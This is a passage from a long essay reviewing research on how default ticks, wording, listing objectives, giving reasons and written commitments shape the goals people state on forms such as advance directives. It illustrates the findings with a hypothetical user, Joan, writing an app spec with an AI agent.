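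Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues tested what happens when someone has a reason to depart from the directive. In their experiment, reported on a research poster, 1,706 people took the role of a patient or a patient's spouse. Those playing patients completed a directive with either comfort care or nothing already ticked. Everyone then imagined that the patient would die without life support but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter. People were more likely to override a choice of comfort care if it came from the pre-ticked form, with odds about 1.5 times as high. They were no more likely to override the choice of a patient who had rejected the pre-ticked option.

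Cloughesy and colleagues attribute this to lower confidence in choices made on a form with defaults. Another partial explanation may be that ticking comfort by default adds people to the comfort group who would otherwise have chosen differently, and who probably cared less about comfort to begin with. Either way, two patients' directives can state the same choice even though one patient would insist on it and the other would readily give it up.

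### Whether the forms changed patients' care

*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports a later, larger trial by Halpern's team, which used the same three kinds of form. The researchers enrolled 515 seriously ill patients from 20 clinics and followed them for a median of 18 months. After withdrawals and exclusions, 492 remained, of whom 264 (54 percent) returned a valid directive. The table compares the share choosing comfort in the two trials.

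| Patients counted | Comfort ticked | Nothing ticked | Life extension ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 trial, forms returned | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| 2013 trial, everyone assigned a form | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 2020 trial, forms returned | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| 2020 trial, all 492 patients | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

The same arithmetic suggests that 26 percent of those who returned a form followed the tick (63.5 − 37.5), with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 40. This is a better estimate than the original 34 percent because it is based on many more patients, although an even larger share of the forms was not returned.

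The different answers didn't detectably change patients' care. Patients given the comfort form had a median of 554 hospital-free days, compared with 550 for the life-extension form and 486 for the unmarked form. The researchers designed the trial to check that pre-ticking an option didn't reduce this number, and they found no reduction. Quality of life, place of death, hospital admissions and the cost of hospital care didn't differ between the groups either.

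Every group received an advance directive to complete, so the trial compared forms with one another and can't show whether having a directive affects care. It also had little chance of detecting whether the ticks affected care. Across all 492 patients, the share choosing comfort differed by only 12 percentage points between the comfort form and the life-extension form. Even if each of those extra comfort directives had given a patient 50 more days out of hospital, the group's average would have risen by only about 6 days, while individual patients differed by hundreds of days. A directive also applies only if the patient loses capacity. The lack of a difference in care therefore can't show whether patients had adopted the goals on their forms, or whether they would have kept them over the following years.

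### Blank boxes, order and wording

A form's wording can set a default even when no box is pre-ticked. Kressel, Chapman and Leventhal (2007), in *The Influence of Default Options on the Expression of End-of-Life Treatment Preferences*, mailed directives to outpatients aged 65 or over. One version asked when they would want treatment withheld, so a blank counted as wanting treatment. Another asked when they would want treatment provided, so a blank counted as refusing it. Patients favoured treatment more when a blank counted as wanting it. Those who had to make an explicit choice for each situation fell in between.

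Only 106 patients replied, 27 percent of those contacted, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the design shows how a form can record a goal when the patient gives no answer. If a patient skips a line about ventilators because she finds it upsetting, one version of the form records that she wants a ventilator and the other records that she doesn't.

The order of the options seems to matter less than a default. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives* (2023), Ye, Ma and colleagues tested the two separately by giving each of 179 Chinese patients with advanced cancer one of four forms. Two forms listed comfort first and two listed life extension first, and in each pair one form had the first option already ticked. When comfort came first, 33 percent chose it if it was already ticked and 16 percent if it was not. When life extension came first, 66 percent chose it if it was already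 ticked and 37 percent if it was not.

On the forms without ticks, patients weren't more likely to choose a goal when it came first. 58 percent chose life extension when it came second, compared with 37 percent when it came first. Order made no difference to most of the specific treatments, although more patients accepted two palliative care packages when these came first. The patients knew that their answers wouldn't affect their treatment, so they may have taken less care than people filling in a real directive. Still, the study suggests that the X accounted for most of the effect in Halpern's trials.

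Wording can change answers even when the care on offer is the same. British forms tend to present comfort care as a refusal of treatment. In *End-of-Life Preferences*, Hodges, Stoyanova and Galizzi (2023) tested this wording on 801 UK adults, who had to choose between comfort and living longer. For half of them, the comfort option began with a statement that they wished to exercise their right to refuse treatment, and the other option began by accepting the care available. The other half saw the same options without these openings. With the neutral wording, 84 percent chose comfort, compared with 65 percent when it was worded as a refusal.

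Hodges and colleagues suspect that people took refusing treatment to mean getting no care, though they didn't ask participants about this. Participants were 34 years old on average and weren't selected for illness, so patients facing the decision might respond differently. A real British form, unlike the one in the experiment, has no option for requesting life-prolonging care. Someone who dislikes the idea of refusing treatment may therefore never fill it in, and so never state a goal.

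The wording had no significant effect on the same people's answers about specific treatments, but those answers fitted poorly with the overall goals they had just chosen. Three-quarters had put comfort ahead of a longer life, yet 80 percent accepted dialysis and 68 percent accepted a ventilator. In Loewenstein's experiment, by contrast, the ticks changed answers about treatments, while more than three-quarters of people chose comfort as the overall goal whatever was ticked. Halpern's patients were influenced in both their overall goals and their treatment choices. We can't safely assume that the general goals on a form are more settled than the specific ones, or the reverse.

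### Why people keep the ticked option

Psychologists usually give three explanations for the effect of defaults, and each implies something different about what people want.

The simplest explanation for a default's effect is effort. Crossing out a default tick takes a little work, and deciding what you want may take a lot. A patient too tired to cross out the tick may have a settled goal that the form misstates, while one too tired to decide may have no goal yet. More thought doesn't necessarily change the answer, though. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, a randomised trial, seriously ill hospital patients encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices as those who had to respond intuitively. The trial didn't compare ticked and unticked forms, so it is only indirect evidence about defaults.

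People may also see a tick as a recommendation. A patient might reasonably think that a hospital ticks the option its doctors consider best, and taking advice is a good way to form a goal. But a patient who learns that the tick was random should become less attached to that goal. Halpern's patients knew from the start that chance would decide which type of form they received, and Loewenstein told his participants that others had the opposite option ticked. The ticks still influenced both groups, so recommendation can't be the whole explanation.

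The remaining explanation is that a tick creates a reference point. People treat the ticked option as something they already have, and think of choosing the alternative as giving it up. In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010) asked people to imagine that a contractor had fitted their home with either cheap, inefficient light bulbs or expensive, efficient ones, and would swap them for the other kind without charging for labour. In the first experiment, 44 percent chose the cheap bulbs when these were already installed, compared with 20 percent when the efficient bulbs were.

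Before choosing, participants had listed their thoughts about the decision. They tended to list more points in favour of the installed bulbs, and to list them earlier, and these differences statistically accounted for the default's effect. Neither reported effort nor a sense that the contractor was recommending the bulbs predicted who kept them. In a later experiment, Dinner and colleagues controlled which reasons people listed first. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when people started with reasons favouring the installed bulbs, but by only 7 points, which could have been chance, when they started with reasons favouring the alternative.

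If the same thing happens on a medical form, patients who leave a pre-ticked box ticked may sincerely prefer that option when they sign, because the reasons for it came to mind first. They aren't necessarily careless or deferential. But choosing a light bulb is very different from deciding about life support, and Dinner and colleagues expect the importance of each explanation to vary with the situation.

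Joan could leave a pre-ticked goal of saving 10 percent in place for any of three reasons. If she couldn't be bothered to untick it, she might never move any money. If she took 10 percent as the agent's advice, she might change her mind if she learned that the figure came from a standard template. If the tick made her picture an emergency fund before she thought of the restaurant meals she would miss, she would sincerely want to save when she approved the page, but she might no longer want to by the third payday.

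## What putting wants into words leaves out or overweights

Without the ticks, the sample answers and the loaded wording, Joan's form would be a blank page headed "What do you want the app to do?" She would still have to remember what matters to her and put it into words. People leave out a great deal when they do this, and having to explain what they want can lead them to give too much weight to whatever is easy to explain.

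### How much people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well business students could list their own objectives for decisions they knew well. In the first study, 62 students imagined choosing an MBA programme, which they had all done before, and wrote down everything that mattered to them. They then read a master list of 28 objectives, such as location and the availability of electives, ticked the ones that applied to them, and matched those to the ones they had written. A ticked objective that matched nothing on a student's own list counted as an omission.

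The second study repeated this with 70 executive MBA students. The third involved 28 students who were looking for a summer internship. They had a week to think about their lists, received a reminder after three days, and could consult other people, but they left out about as much as everyone else.

| Decision | Objectives ticked as relevant | Already on the student's own list | Omitted | Share omitted |
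|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Executive MBA programme | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

Many of the omitted objectives were important. In the first study, 71 percent of students had left out at least one of their five highest-ranked objectives, and 10 percent had left out the one they ranked first. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written themselves, and the figures were higher, at 79 and 35 percent. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship students rated the objectives they had omitted 6.8 on average and those they had written 7.4.

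Keeney had seen something similar while consulting for Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them amend their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 objectives, but the average executive named only 14 (36 percent). The group agreed that the full list represented the company's objectives. This is weaker evidence than the student studies, because an executive can accept a colleague's objective for the company without having held it before.

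### Whether the master list created the objectives

Showing students a list of 28 sensible objectives can also suggest new ones to them. A student who had never thought about a school's alumni network may tick "alumni support" because it sounds like something an applicant should care about. If many students did this, the omission figures include goals that students got from the list and items that they ticked but soon forgot.

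Bond and colleagues consider one version of this objection, that students ticked extra items to look thorough. They reply that the students were anonymous and that people wouldn't rate such items as highly important. In the internship study, they also added a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, to the list that students rated. It scored only 2.9 out of 9, so students didn't rate everything on the list as important. But students had ticked all the omitted objectives a few days earlier and had never ticked the bogus one. Someone who ticks an item because it sounds right may rate it highly for the same reason.

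Better evidence comes from a later experiment that asked people for more objectives without suggesting any. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. Some then had to review their lists for anything missing, and they added only 0.55 on average. Others first read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, and that the missing ones matter just as much. They added 2.77. Across the whole experiment, students rated the added objectives 7.23 out of 9, compared with 7.28 for the original ones.

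This gives an estimate of omissions that doesn't depend on a master list. If students could produce about 6.4 + 2.8 = 9.2 objectives unaided, their first lists left out 2.8 of them, or 30 percent. Other students, who were told to add at least nine objectives, added 4.87 on average, which would raise the figure to 43 percent. But pressure to add more may lead people to invent objectives, and even the milder warning told students they had probably missed half. People seem to leave out around a third of what they could have said, and perhaps more.

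None of these studies checked whether the omitted objectives affected what people chose. Suppose Joan's page doesn't mention her husband's old phone, but she has already turned down two apps that wouldn't run on it. Those refusals would show that she held the goal before any list reminded her of it. The page would be a misstatement, because a reader would think she didn't care which phones the app ran on. Most omissions are probably like this. But some of the objectives students ticked on the master list must have been new to them, and these would be cases of formation or passing answers.

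### What helps people remember

Bond and colleagues also asked students why they had missed so much, this time after an exercise about buying a poster. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49 percent said they had thought too narrowly, for example by getting stuck on a few aspects, and 36 percent said they hadn't thought hard enough. Only 6 percent said they couldn't put their objectives into words.

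To check for narrow thinking, the researchers sorted the objectives from the earlier studies into four categories. In the first study, students had written an average of 2.60 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.58 in the one they covered worst. Even coverage would have produced averages of 1.84 and 1.36. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers ranked each student's categories by how many objectives the student had written in them. With that ranking, chance alone would nearly always give the top category more than its share.

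Some experiments tested whether headings help people leave out fewer objectives. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added 4.5 more when they saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". But having a second chance to think may also have helped. In the next experiment, 158 MBA students made only one attempt. Those who had headings from the start wrote more objectives than those with a blank page (12.7 compared with 9.2), but when they later checked a master list, both groups found they had left out an average of 7.9 objectives. The headings seem to have made their lists more detailed without making them more complete.

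A third group in that experiment received four sample objectives "to get you started", three of which were about reputation or rankings. On average, these students found 10.8 objectives on the master list that they had left out. Seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, which may have happened here. If the students didn't count the printed samples as their own, that may also explain some of the difference.

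Spec-first agents often give people samples of this kind. Joan's agent drafted five goals, and she spent her time correcting those five. Bond and colleagues recommend that people start by listing their objectives without help, then try to roughly double that number, and consult a ready-made list only at the end. The agent could follow this advice by asking Joan for her own list before showing her a draft, and telling her that most people miss a lot on the first attempt. Just asking "Anything else?" would probably help little, since only 20 percent of the students who were just asked to review their lists added anything, compared with 88 percent of those given the warning.

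### When people have to give reasons

Joan's form also had a box for reasons. Experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues suggest that explaining a goal can change it.

In the best-known experiment, from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students rated five strawberry jams, ranging from the experts' favourite to one near the bottom of their ranking. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an excerpt from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks. For students who had given reasons, the correlation was 0.11, which is almost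 no relationship.

In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion (here, other students' evaluations) than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons can focus people's attention on poor criteria, whereas evaluating every attribute can make the options look more alike. Any long requirements form carries the second risk. If Joan has to score 40 features, she may give most of them a 6 or a 7, and the few she really cares about will no longer stand out.

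Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, then looked at how people later felt about their choices. They showed 43 female undergraduates five posters: two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". A randomly chosen half described why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others answered questions about their studies and career plans. After rating the posters, the students learned that they could take one home and picked it while nobody was watching.

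Of the 21 students who hadn't given reasons, 20 (95 percent) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64 percent). About 25 days later, the researchers reached 40 of the 43 students by phone and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation on the combined measures. The two groups had liked their chosen posters equally at the start, so the difference appeared only after they took them home.

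### How reasons might change a choice

Wilson and colleagues think that people often can't describe how they usually judge things, and that when asked for reasons, they look for ones that come to mind easily and sound plausible, whether or not these had much to do with why they liked something. *Magic at the marketplace*, a 2010 supermarket experiment, shows that people can produce such reasons. Researchers secretly switched the samples, so that shoppers explained why they had preferred one jam or tea while tasting the one they had rejected. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

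The reasons people find may favour a different option from the one they liked. In the poster study, students found about twice as many reasons to like each humorous poster as to dislike it (1.95 compared with 0.92). For the paintings, the reasons were more evenly balanced (1.59 compared with 1.20), even though students who gave no reasons greatly preferred the paintings. Students presumably found it easier to explain why a cat on a rope was funny than why a Monet was beautiful.

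People then adopt the attitude that their reasons suggest. The more favourable a student's reasons for a poster were, the higher she rated it, with an average correlation of 0.93. She chose her poster while those reasons were still fresh in her mind. At home, she stopped asking herself why she liked it and gradually went back to judging it as she usually would.

Suppose Joan is comparing two designs for her app. One is calm and pleasant to use, though she can't say exactly why, and the other is cluttered but full of features she can name. She scores each design out of 10 for feel and for features. Feel normally makes up 70 percent of her judgement and features 30 percent, but having to write her reasons on a form temporarily reverses those weights.

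| | Calm design | Cluttered design |
|---|---|---|
| How it feels to use | 9 | 4 |
| Features she can name | 4 | 8 |
| Overall, with her usual weights | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Overall, while giving reasons | 5.5 | 6.8 |

She writes down the cluttered design. Three weeks later, she is back to weighing things as she usually does, and she would score the app she is using 5.2 and the one she could have had 7.5.

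If the students had a settled liking for the paintings, giving reasons seems to have temporarily changed what they wanted. By the time of the phone call, the posters some had chosen no longer matched what they liked. If a student had no settled taste in posters, her choice was a passing answer. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because the researchers didn't measure what anyone liked before asking for reasons.

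The explanation doesn't account very well for the students who gave reasons but still took a painting. They scored −0.10 on the satisfaction scale, compared with 0.23 for control students who took a painting. On this explanation, the two groups should have been equally happy, since both had the kind of poster most people preferred. The six students who gave reasons, took a humorous poster and answered the phone scored −0.45, the lowest figure, as expected. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but giving reasons may also have reduced satisfaction in some other way.

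### Objections to the experiments

The jam experiment uses experts as the standard for taste, but someone who likes a jam that the experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues raise this objection, which is partly why the poster study measured people's own satisfaction. The objection matters less if the question is only whether giving reasons changes what people say they like, because a difference between the groups would show that even if the experts are no authority on jam. But a lower correlation with the experts could mean that giving reasons made the ratings more random. The poster study is more convincing here too, because the students who gave reasons shifted in a particular direction, towards the humorous posters.

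In The MIT Press Reader, Newell and Shanks make two further criticisms of the jam experiment. Students may have made their ratings match their reasons because they expected someone to check for consistency. Most also tasted all five jams before explaining their opinions, so they may have mixed up the jams or forgotten how they tasted. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons for each jam straight after tasting it, and they agreed with the experts more closely. With so few students, this is only weak evidence.

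Both criticisms are weaker against the poster study. The posters stayed in view while the students wrote about them, so memory wasn't a problem. The experimenter threw away the students' written reasons before they rated anything, and they rated and chose in private. They may still have wanted to be consistent in their own eyes, but that wouldn't explain why they were less satisfied weeks later. If anything, it should have helped them stay happy with their choices, since people usually come to like what they have chosen a little more.

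The small samples are a more serious weakness. The satisfaction result depends on 40 people, and the difference in choices comes from eight students who took a humorous poster after giving reasons, compared with one who took one without giving reasons. A demonstration of the jam experiment by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel shows a similar pattern, with correlations of nearly 0.6 and less than 0.2, but it adds little because they don't give a sample size. A study by Nalini Ambady is more useful, although it tested how well people judge others, not how well they know what they want. People who watched short video clips of teachers and spent a minute listing reasons after each clip judged the teachers much less accurately than those who answered immediately or simply waited a minute.

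Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made a related claim, that people make better complex decisions when a distraction stops them from thinking consciously. In one of their studies, 60 percent of distracted participants chose the best of four cars, compared with 25 percent of those who had thought carefully. Many later studies, including one with almost 400 participants, found no such advantage. These results cast doubt on the benefits of distraction, but they don't show that giving reasons is harmless, because the people in those studies who thought carefully didn't have to explain their preferences.

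Psychologists also disagree about how well people understand their own choices. In one study, 13 stockbrokers rated how much they relied on different pieces of information when picking stocks, and their ratings correlated only 0.34 with what their picks revealed. Brokers and other experts tend to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate that of major ones. Newell and Shanks (2014) argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that such results partly reflect poor ways of asking. In another study, family doctors looked at 12 charts showing how different doctors weighed symptoms and test results, and chose the three that seemed closest to their own approach. Ten months after making the decisions their own charts were based on, about half included their own chart in the three, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

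Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. But the more recent *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* reports five studies in which participants were often highly accurate about how they had made their decisions, although their accuracy varied a lot.

We can judge what a reasons box might do without settling this dispute. People could know exactly why they are choosing a poster and still choose differently because someone asked them to explain. Newell and Shanks accept that focusing on reasons can change people's choices, but they deny that this proves the original preference came from an unconscious process. They also say that very few studies show the new choices to be objectively worse.

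### When giving reasons helps

Giving reasons is least likely to mislead people who know the subject. In the poster study, students who had taken few art courses were much less satisfied if they had given reasons (−0.54, compared with 0.21 for those who hadn't). Among students who had taken more courses, the scores were nearly the same (−0.02 with reasons and 0.14 without). This difference between the groups could be due to chance, but an earlier study found the same pattern for political attitudes. Wilson and colleagues think that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs, so whichever reasons come to mind are likely to support what they already thought.

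Giving reasons is also safer when the qualities that matter are easy to name. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. There are only a few plausible reasons for liking one, and those are probably the real ones. But part of what people like about a painting or a pleasant app is hard to put into words.

When a decision has a right answer, careful reasoning can greatly help people who know enough to use it. Newell and Shanks describe a study by Mamede and colleagues in which expert doctors diagnosed complex cases 50 percent more accurately when they used a structured method to think them through than when they answered immediately. Novice doctors did worse when they deliberated. Martin, who has used both kinds of stock system, can safely explain why he wants overnight updates. Joan is more like the novices when she has to explain on the form why she prefers one screen layout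 to another.

Many lines in a software spec describe things people want for practical reasons, which are easier to put into words than reasons for liking a painting. Joan wants her bank data kept on her phone because she doesn't want a company to have it, and writing that down is unlikely to change her mind. It may even help the agent, which could otherwise store the data on the phone but send copies elsewhere. If the form had also asked why she wanted to "reduce total monthly spending", she might have noticed that she was bothered by overdraft fees and didn't particularly want to spend less.

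Justifying a goal of separate spending is riskier, because it's easy to type "accountability" in a box and much harder to explain why it was pleasant not to know who had bought what. Joan may have taken on the goal because she could defend it, much as the students took home the cat. Unlike most of theirs, her new preference hasn't faded after a month. This may be because the experimenter threw away what the students had written, while Joan still sees her sentence about accountability whenever she opens the project.

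## What happens to a goal after it is written down

A month after approving her page, Joan moves money into savings every payday but deletes the Sunday summaries unread. Both goals came from the same form, and she had held neither before. Psychologists have several ideas about why people might keep one stated goal and drop another. The simplest is that just asking people whether they will do something can get them to do it.

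### Asking people what they will do

In 1980, Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would do something socially desirable, such as helping a charity, and did not ask others. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) reports that 31 percent of those who made a prediction later reported doing it, compared with 4 percent of the rest. Psychologists now use "question-behaviour effect" for any change in behaviour caused by asking people about it.

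Reviews that combine many experiments find a much smaller effect than this, so a form is unlikely to turn Joan into a saver just by asking whether she plans to save. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests with about 55,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would go for a health check without being asked about it, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 60 percent.

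Other reviews disagree about the size of the effect. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) found a slightly larger effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) included only randomised trials about health and found almost no effect.

| Review | Studies pooled | Average effect |
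|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 published and unpublished studies | 0.28 |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 published tests | 0.24 |
| Wood and colleagues | The same tests, corrected for publication bias | 0.15 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests | 0.14 |
| Wilding and colleagues | The 27 tests with a low risk of bias | 0.07 |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomised health trials | 0.06 |
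| Miles and colleagues | The 6 trials with a preregistered plan | −0.02 |

More careful studies find smaller effects. Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of 0.20 in studies that didn't assign people at random and 0.07 in randomised trials. In seven studies that reported their results both ways, the effect was 0.42 among people who had completed the questions and 0.08 among everyone the researchers had meant to ask. People who return a questionnaire about giving blood are presumably keener to give it than people who don't, so most of the larger figure probably reflects who replied.

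Unpublished results are another problem. Replying to the review by Wood and colleagues, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out that researchers often test the effect as a side question in a larger project and don't report it if nothing happens. Preregistration guards against this because researchers commit to a published plan before they see the results. Two large registered trials, one on bowel cancer screening with almost 40,000 people and one on organ donation, found that the questions made no difference.

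The six preregistered trials in Miles and colleagues' analysis had 59,053 participants in total. The 95 percent confidence interval for their average effect runs from −0.07 to 0.04, so an average effect as large as 0.1 is unlikely, although results varied a lot from trial to trial. The other 37 trials had an average effect of 0.09. When Miles and colleagues instead divided the trials by risk of bias, the half with the lower risk still showed a small effect of 0.07. They conclude that the effect is real but inconsistent.

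A more recent review, *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025), estimates a larger effect, with patients who answered questions 17 percent more likely to do things like attend a check-up or get vaccinated. But it covers only nine studies, the latest from 2018, and doesn't include the big registered trials on screening and organ donation, so it gives little reason to revise the lower estimates.

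The effect also depends on the question. Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 when researchers asked people to predict what they would do, but only 0.12, which could have been chance, when they asked what people intended to do. People writing a spec are mostly stating intentions. The comparison may understate the effect of asking about intentions, because every study that did so took place outside the laboratory, usually with a long wait before anyone checked what people did. Effects were generally smaller outside the laboratory, and they shrank as the wait got longer.

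They were also larger for behaviour that was easy and socially approved. Wilding and colleagues report an average of 0.61 for flossing (from only three tests) and about zero for cancer screening and drinking. So Joan's form might get her to set up one transfer to a savings account, but a question is unlikely to keep her out of restaurants for a year. Repeating the question may not help much either. *Investigating the link between students learning intentions* reports a randomised trial at Heriot-Watt University in which weekly prompts to set learning intentions for the week ahead had no significant effect on how often first-year business students came to tutorials.

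### Doing more without wanting more

Nearly all of these studies measured behavior, which can change even when people's goals don't. Suppose Joan had always wanted to save but forgot every payday. A question about saving might remind her at the right moment, and she would then save more without her goal having changed.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Spangenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which answering a general question about their intention to buy chocolate bars made people more likely to choose brands they already liked and less likely to choose brands they disliked. The question seems to have made them act more on their existing tastes. In *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues report laboratory experiments with 302 people in which questions increased both healthy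 and unhealthy snacking, although probably few of the participants had adopted the goal of eating worse.

Another explanation is that a question may remind people that they have fallen short of their own standards, and they may act to relieve the discomfort. Imagining an action may also make it feel more likely or more natural when the chance comes. Or the question may lead people to form an intention they didn't have before, which would be formation in the full sense. Spangenberg and colleagues found some support for each of these kinds of explanation. Wood and colleagues found little support for the ones they tested. For example, if imagining the action were responsible, the effect should have been larger where the action was easier to picture, but it was smaller. Both teams had to infer what people thought and felt from features of the studies, such as the wording of the question, so neither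 review can settle which explanation is right.

Research on political opinions comes closer to testing whether people stick to an answer because they gave it. Survey researchers have long worried that people who state an opinion at the start of an experiment will cling to it and respond less to the argument or news story that follows. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites an influential 2021 study that found no such bias. Its own partial replication used six classic experiments and 13,163 American adults, and it recommends asking for opinions at the start in most cases. Just giving an answer privately, with a click, doesn't seem to make people stick to it.

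### Writing it down where others might see

Signing a page is a stronger commitment than clicking on an answer. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested how much stronger in the 1950s, with 101 students at New York University. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* describes their experiment, a version of Solomon Asch's test of conformity. Students had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see, but on 12 of every 18 trials, everyone else gave the same wrong answer. Each student did two rounds of 18 trials, so there were 24 opportunities to go along with the others.

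Some students sat with three accomplices of the experimenter. The rest sat in separate booths and saw what they took to be other students' answers as lights on a panel. Some students wrote down their own answers before seeing or hearing anyone else's. They wrote on a child's magic pad that they wiped clean after each trial, on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect, or on a sheet that they signed and knew they would have to hand in.

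| What students did with their first judgement | Average errors in booths | Average errors face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it in their heads | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote it on an erasable pad | 3.90 | Not tested |
| Wrote it on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Wrote it on a signed sheet and handed it in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

In the booths, writing on the pad cut errors by about a third, and writing on the sheets cut them by about three-quarters. Students with a pad could still see what they had written when they gave their answer, so reminding students what they had written can't be the only reason the sheets worked better. Unlike the writing on the pad, the writing on the sheets stayed there. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned sheets felt as if other people could see what they had written, although they had been told that nobody would collect the sheets. The sizes of these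 effects are uncertain because each group had only 11 to 13 students.

The students had good reason to stick to their first judgement because it was right. In the same way, if Joan writes "warn me before I go overdrawn" before the agent shows her its draft, she is less likely to drop that goal after reading the draft. But someone who writes down a passing answer, or overlooks a mistake in a draft, may feel the same pressure to stand by it. Deutsch and Gerard also measured only the answers students gave. A student who went along with the others may have known which line was longer. If so, writing changed how honestly he reported his view, but not the view itself.

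### Saying yes by doing something

Forms also differ in how much people have to do to state a goal. In *On Doing the Decision* (1996), Delia Cioffi and Randy Garner describe asking undergraduates to volunteer for a university committee or for a project on sex and AIDS education. Some volunteered by marking two items that said they were willing, and others by skipping two items that said they weren't. They report that students who marked their choice held it more strongly than those who made the same choice by leaving items blank. The difference was still there six weeks later, and it affected what students did about the education project.

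Students who had actively agreed also gave more types of reasons for their decision, and those who had actively refused saw themselves as more resistant to social pressure. Cioffi and Garner think people draw conclusions about themselves from what they have done. Someone who remembers ticking "yes" has evidence that she cares about the project, but someone who left the line blank can easily assume she was in a hurry.

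This comparison shares a weakness with the studies of pre-ticked boxes. Students were randomly assigned a form, but they chose whether to volunteer. A barely interested student might volunteer if that meant skipping two items, but not if it meant marking two. The active volunteers may therefore have been keener from the start, rather than becoming keener by marking the form. Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, an institution should expect a goal that someone wrote or ticked to last longer than one they left in place.

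### How a target changes what counts as a loss

Joan's savings goal includes a number, which can motivate people in a way that a vaguer wish can't. In *Goals as Reference Points* (1999), Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu argue that people treat a target as the line between success and failure, feeling results above it as gains and results below it as losses. A loss generally hurts more than an equal gain pleases, so people will work harder to reach the target than to exceed it.

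Suppose Joan takes home £2,000 a month, so that her 10 percent goal comes to £200. Call the amount she saves *s* and the goal *g*, and assume that a pound of shortfall matters twice as much to her as a pound of surplus:

value = *s* − *g* if she reaches the goal

value = 2(*s* − *g*) if she falls short

She has exactly £200 to put aside when a friend suggests a £50 dinner, which she would enjoy as much as having another £70 in savings. Without a goal, she would go, because the dinner is worth more to her than the £50 it costs. With her goal of £200, dinner would leave her £50 short. Each pound of shortfall feels like losing £2, so the dinner would feel like a £100 loss and she stays at home. If the agent had suggested 5 percent, her goal would have been £100. She would have gone to dinner, because she would still have had £150 left to save.

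Joan likes dinner equally and earns the same in all three cases, so whether she goes out depends only on the number. If she also makes choices like this away from the app, she has come to hold the goal, no matter how casually the agent picked 10 percent. This may be why she turned down the holiday.

A target can also stop motivating people once they fall far behind it. Heath and colleagues argue that each extra pound of shortfall hurts less than the one before. A woman who is £20 short of her target for the month may skip a takeaway to make up the difference, but if a broken boiler leaves her £180 short, she may decide that the month is lost and order the takeaway. Much of their evidence comes from people's judgements about characters in short stories, such as how someone would feel after missing a target for sit-ups. This is better evidence of how people expect targets to feel than of how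 a goal written in a spec affects its author over a year.

### Choosing, explaining and trusting the record

Joan has to leave some goals out, and choosing one goal over another seems to make the chosen one a little more attractive, even in studies that correct for the artefact Chen and Risen identified. The effect is large enough to turn a near tie into a mild preference, but it would rarely reverse a strong one.

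Thinking about a goal again after choosing it can add to the effect. Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2011) found that people who deliberated about a goal they had already decided on became more committed to it. They focused on the advantages of pursuing it, apparently to defend the decision. Many approval forms include a final step where customers confirm that they are sure. A customer who has already decided may use that step to collect more arguments for the choice.

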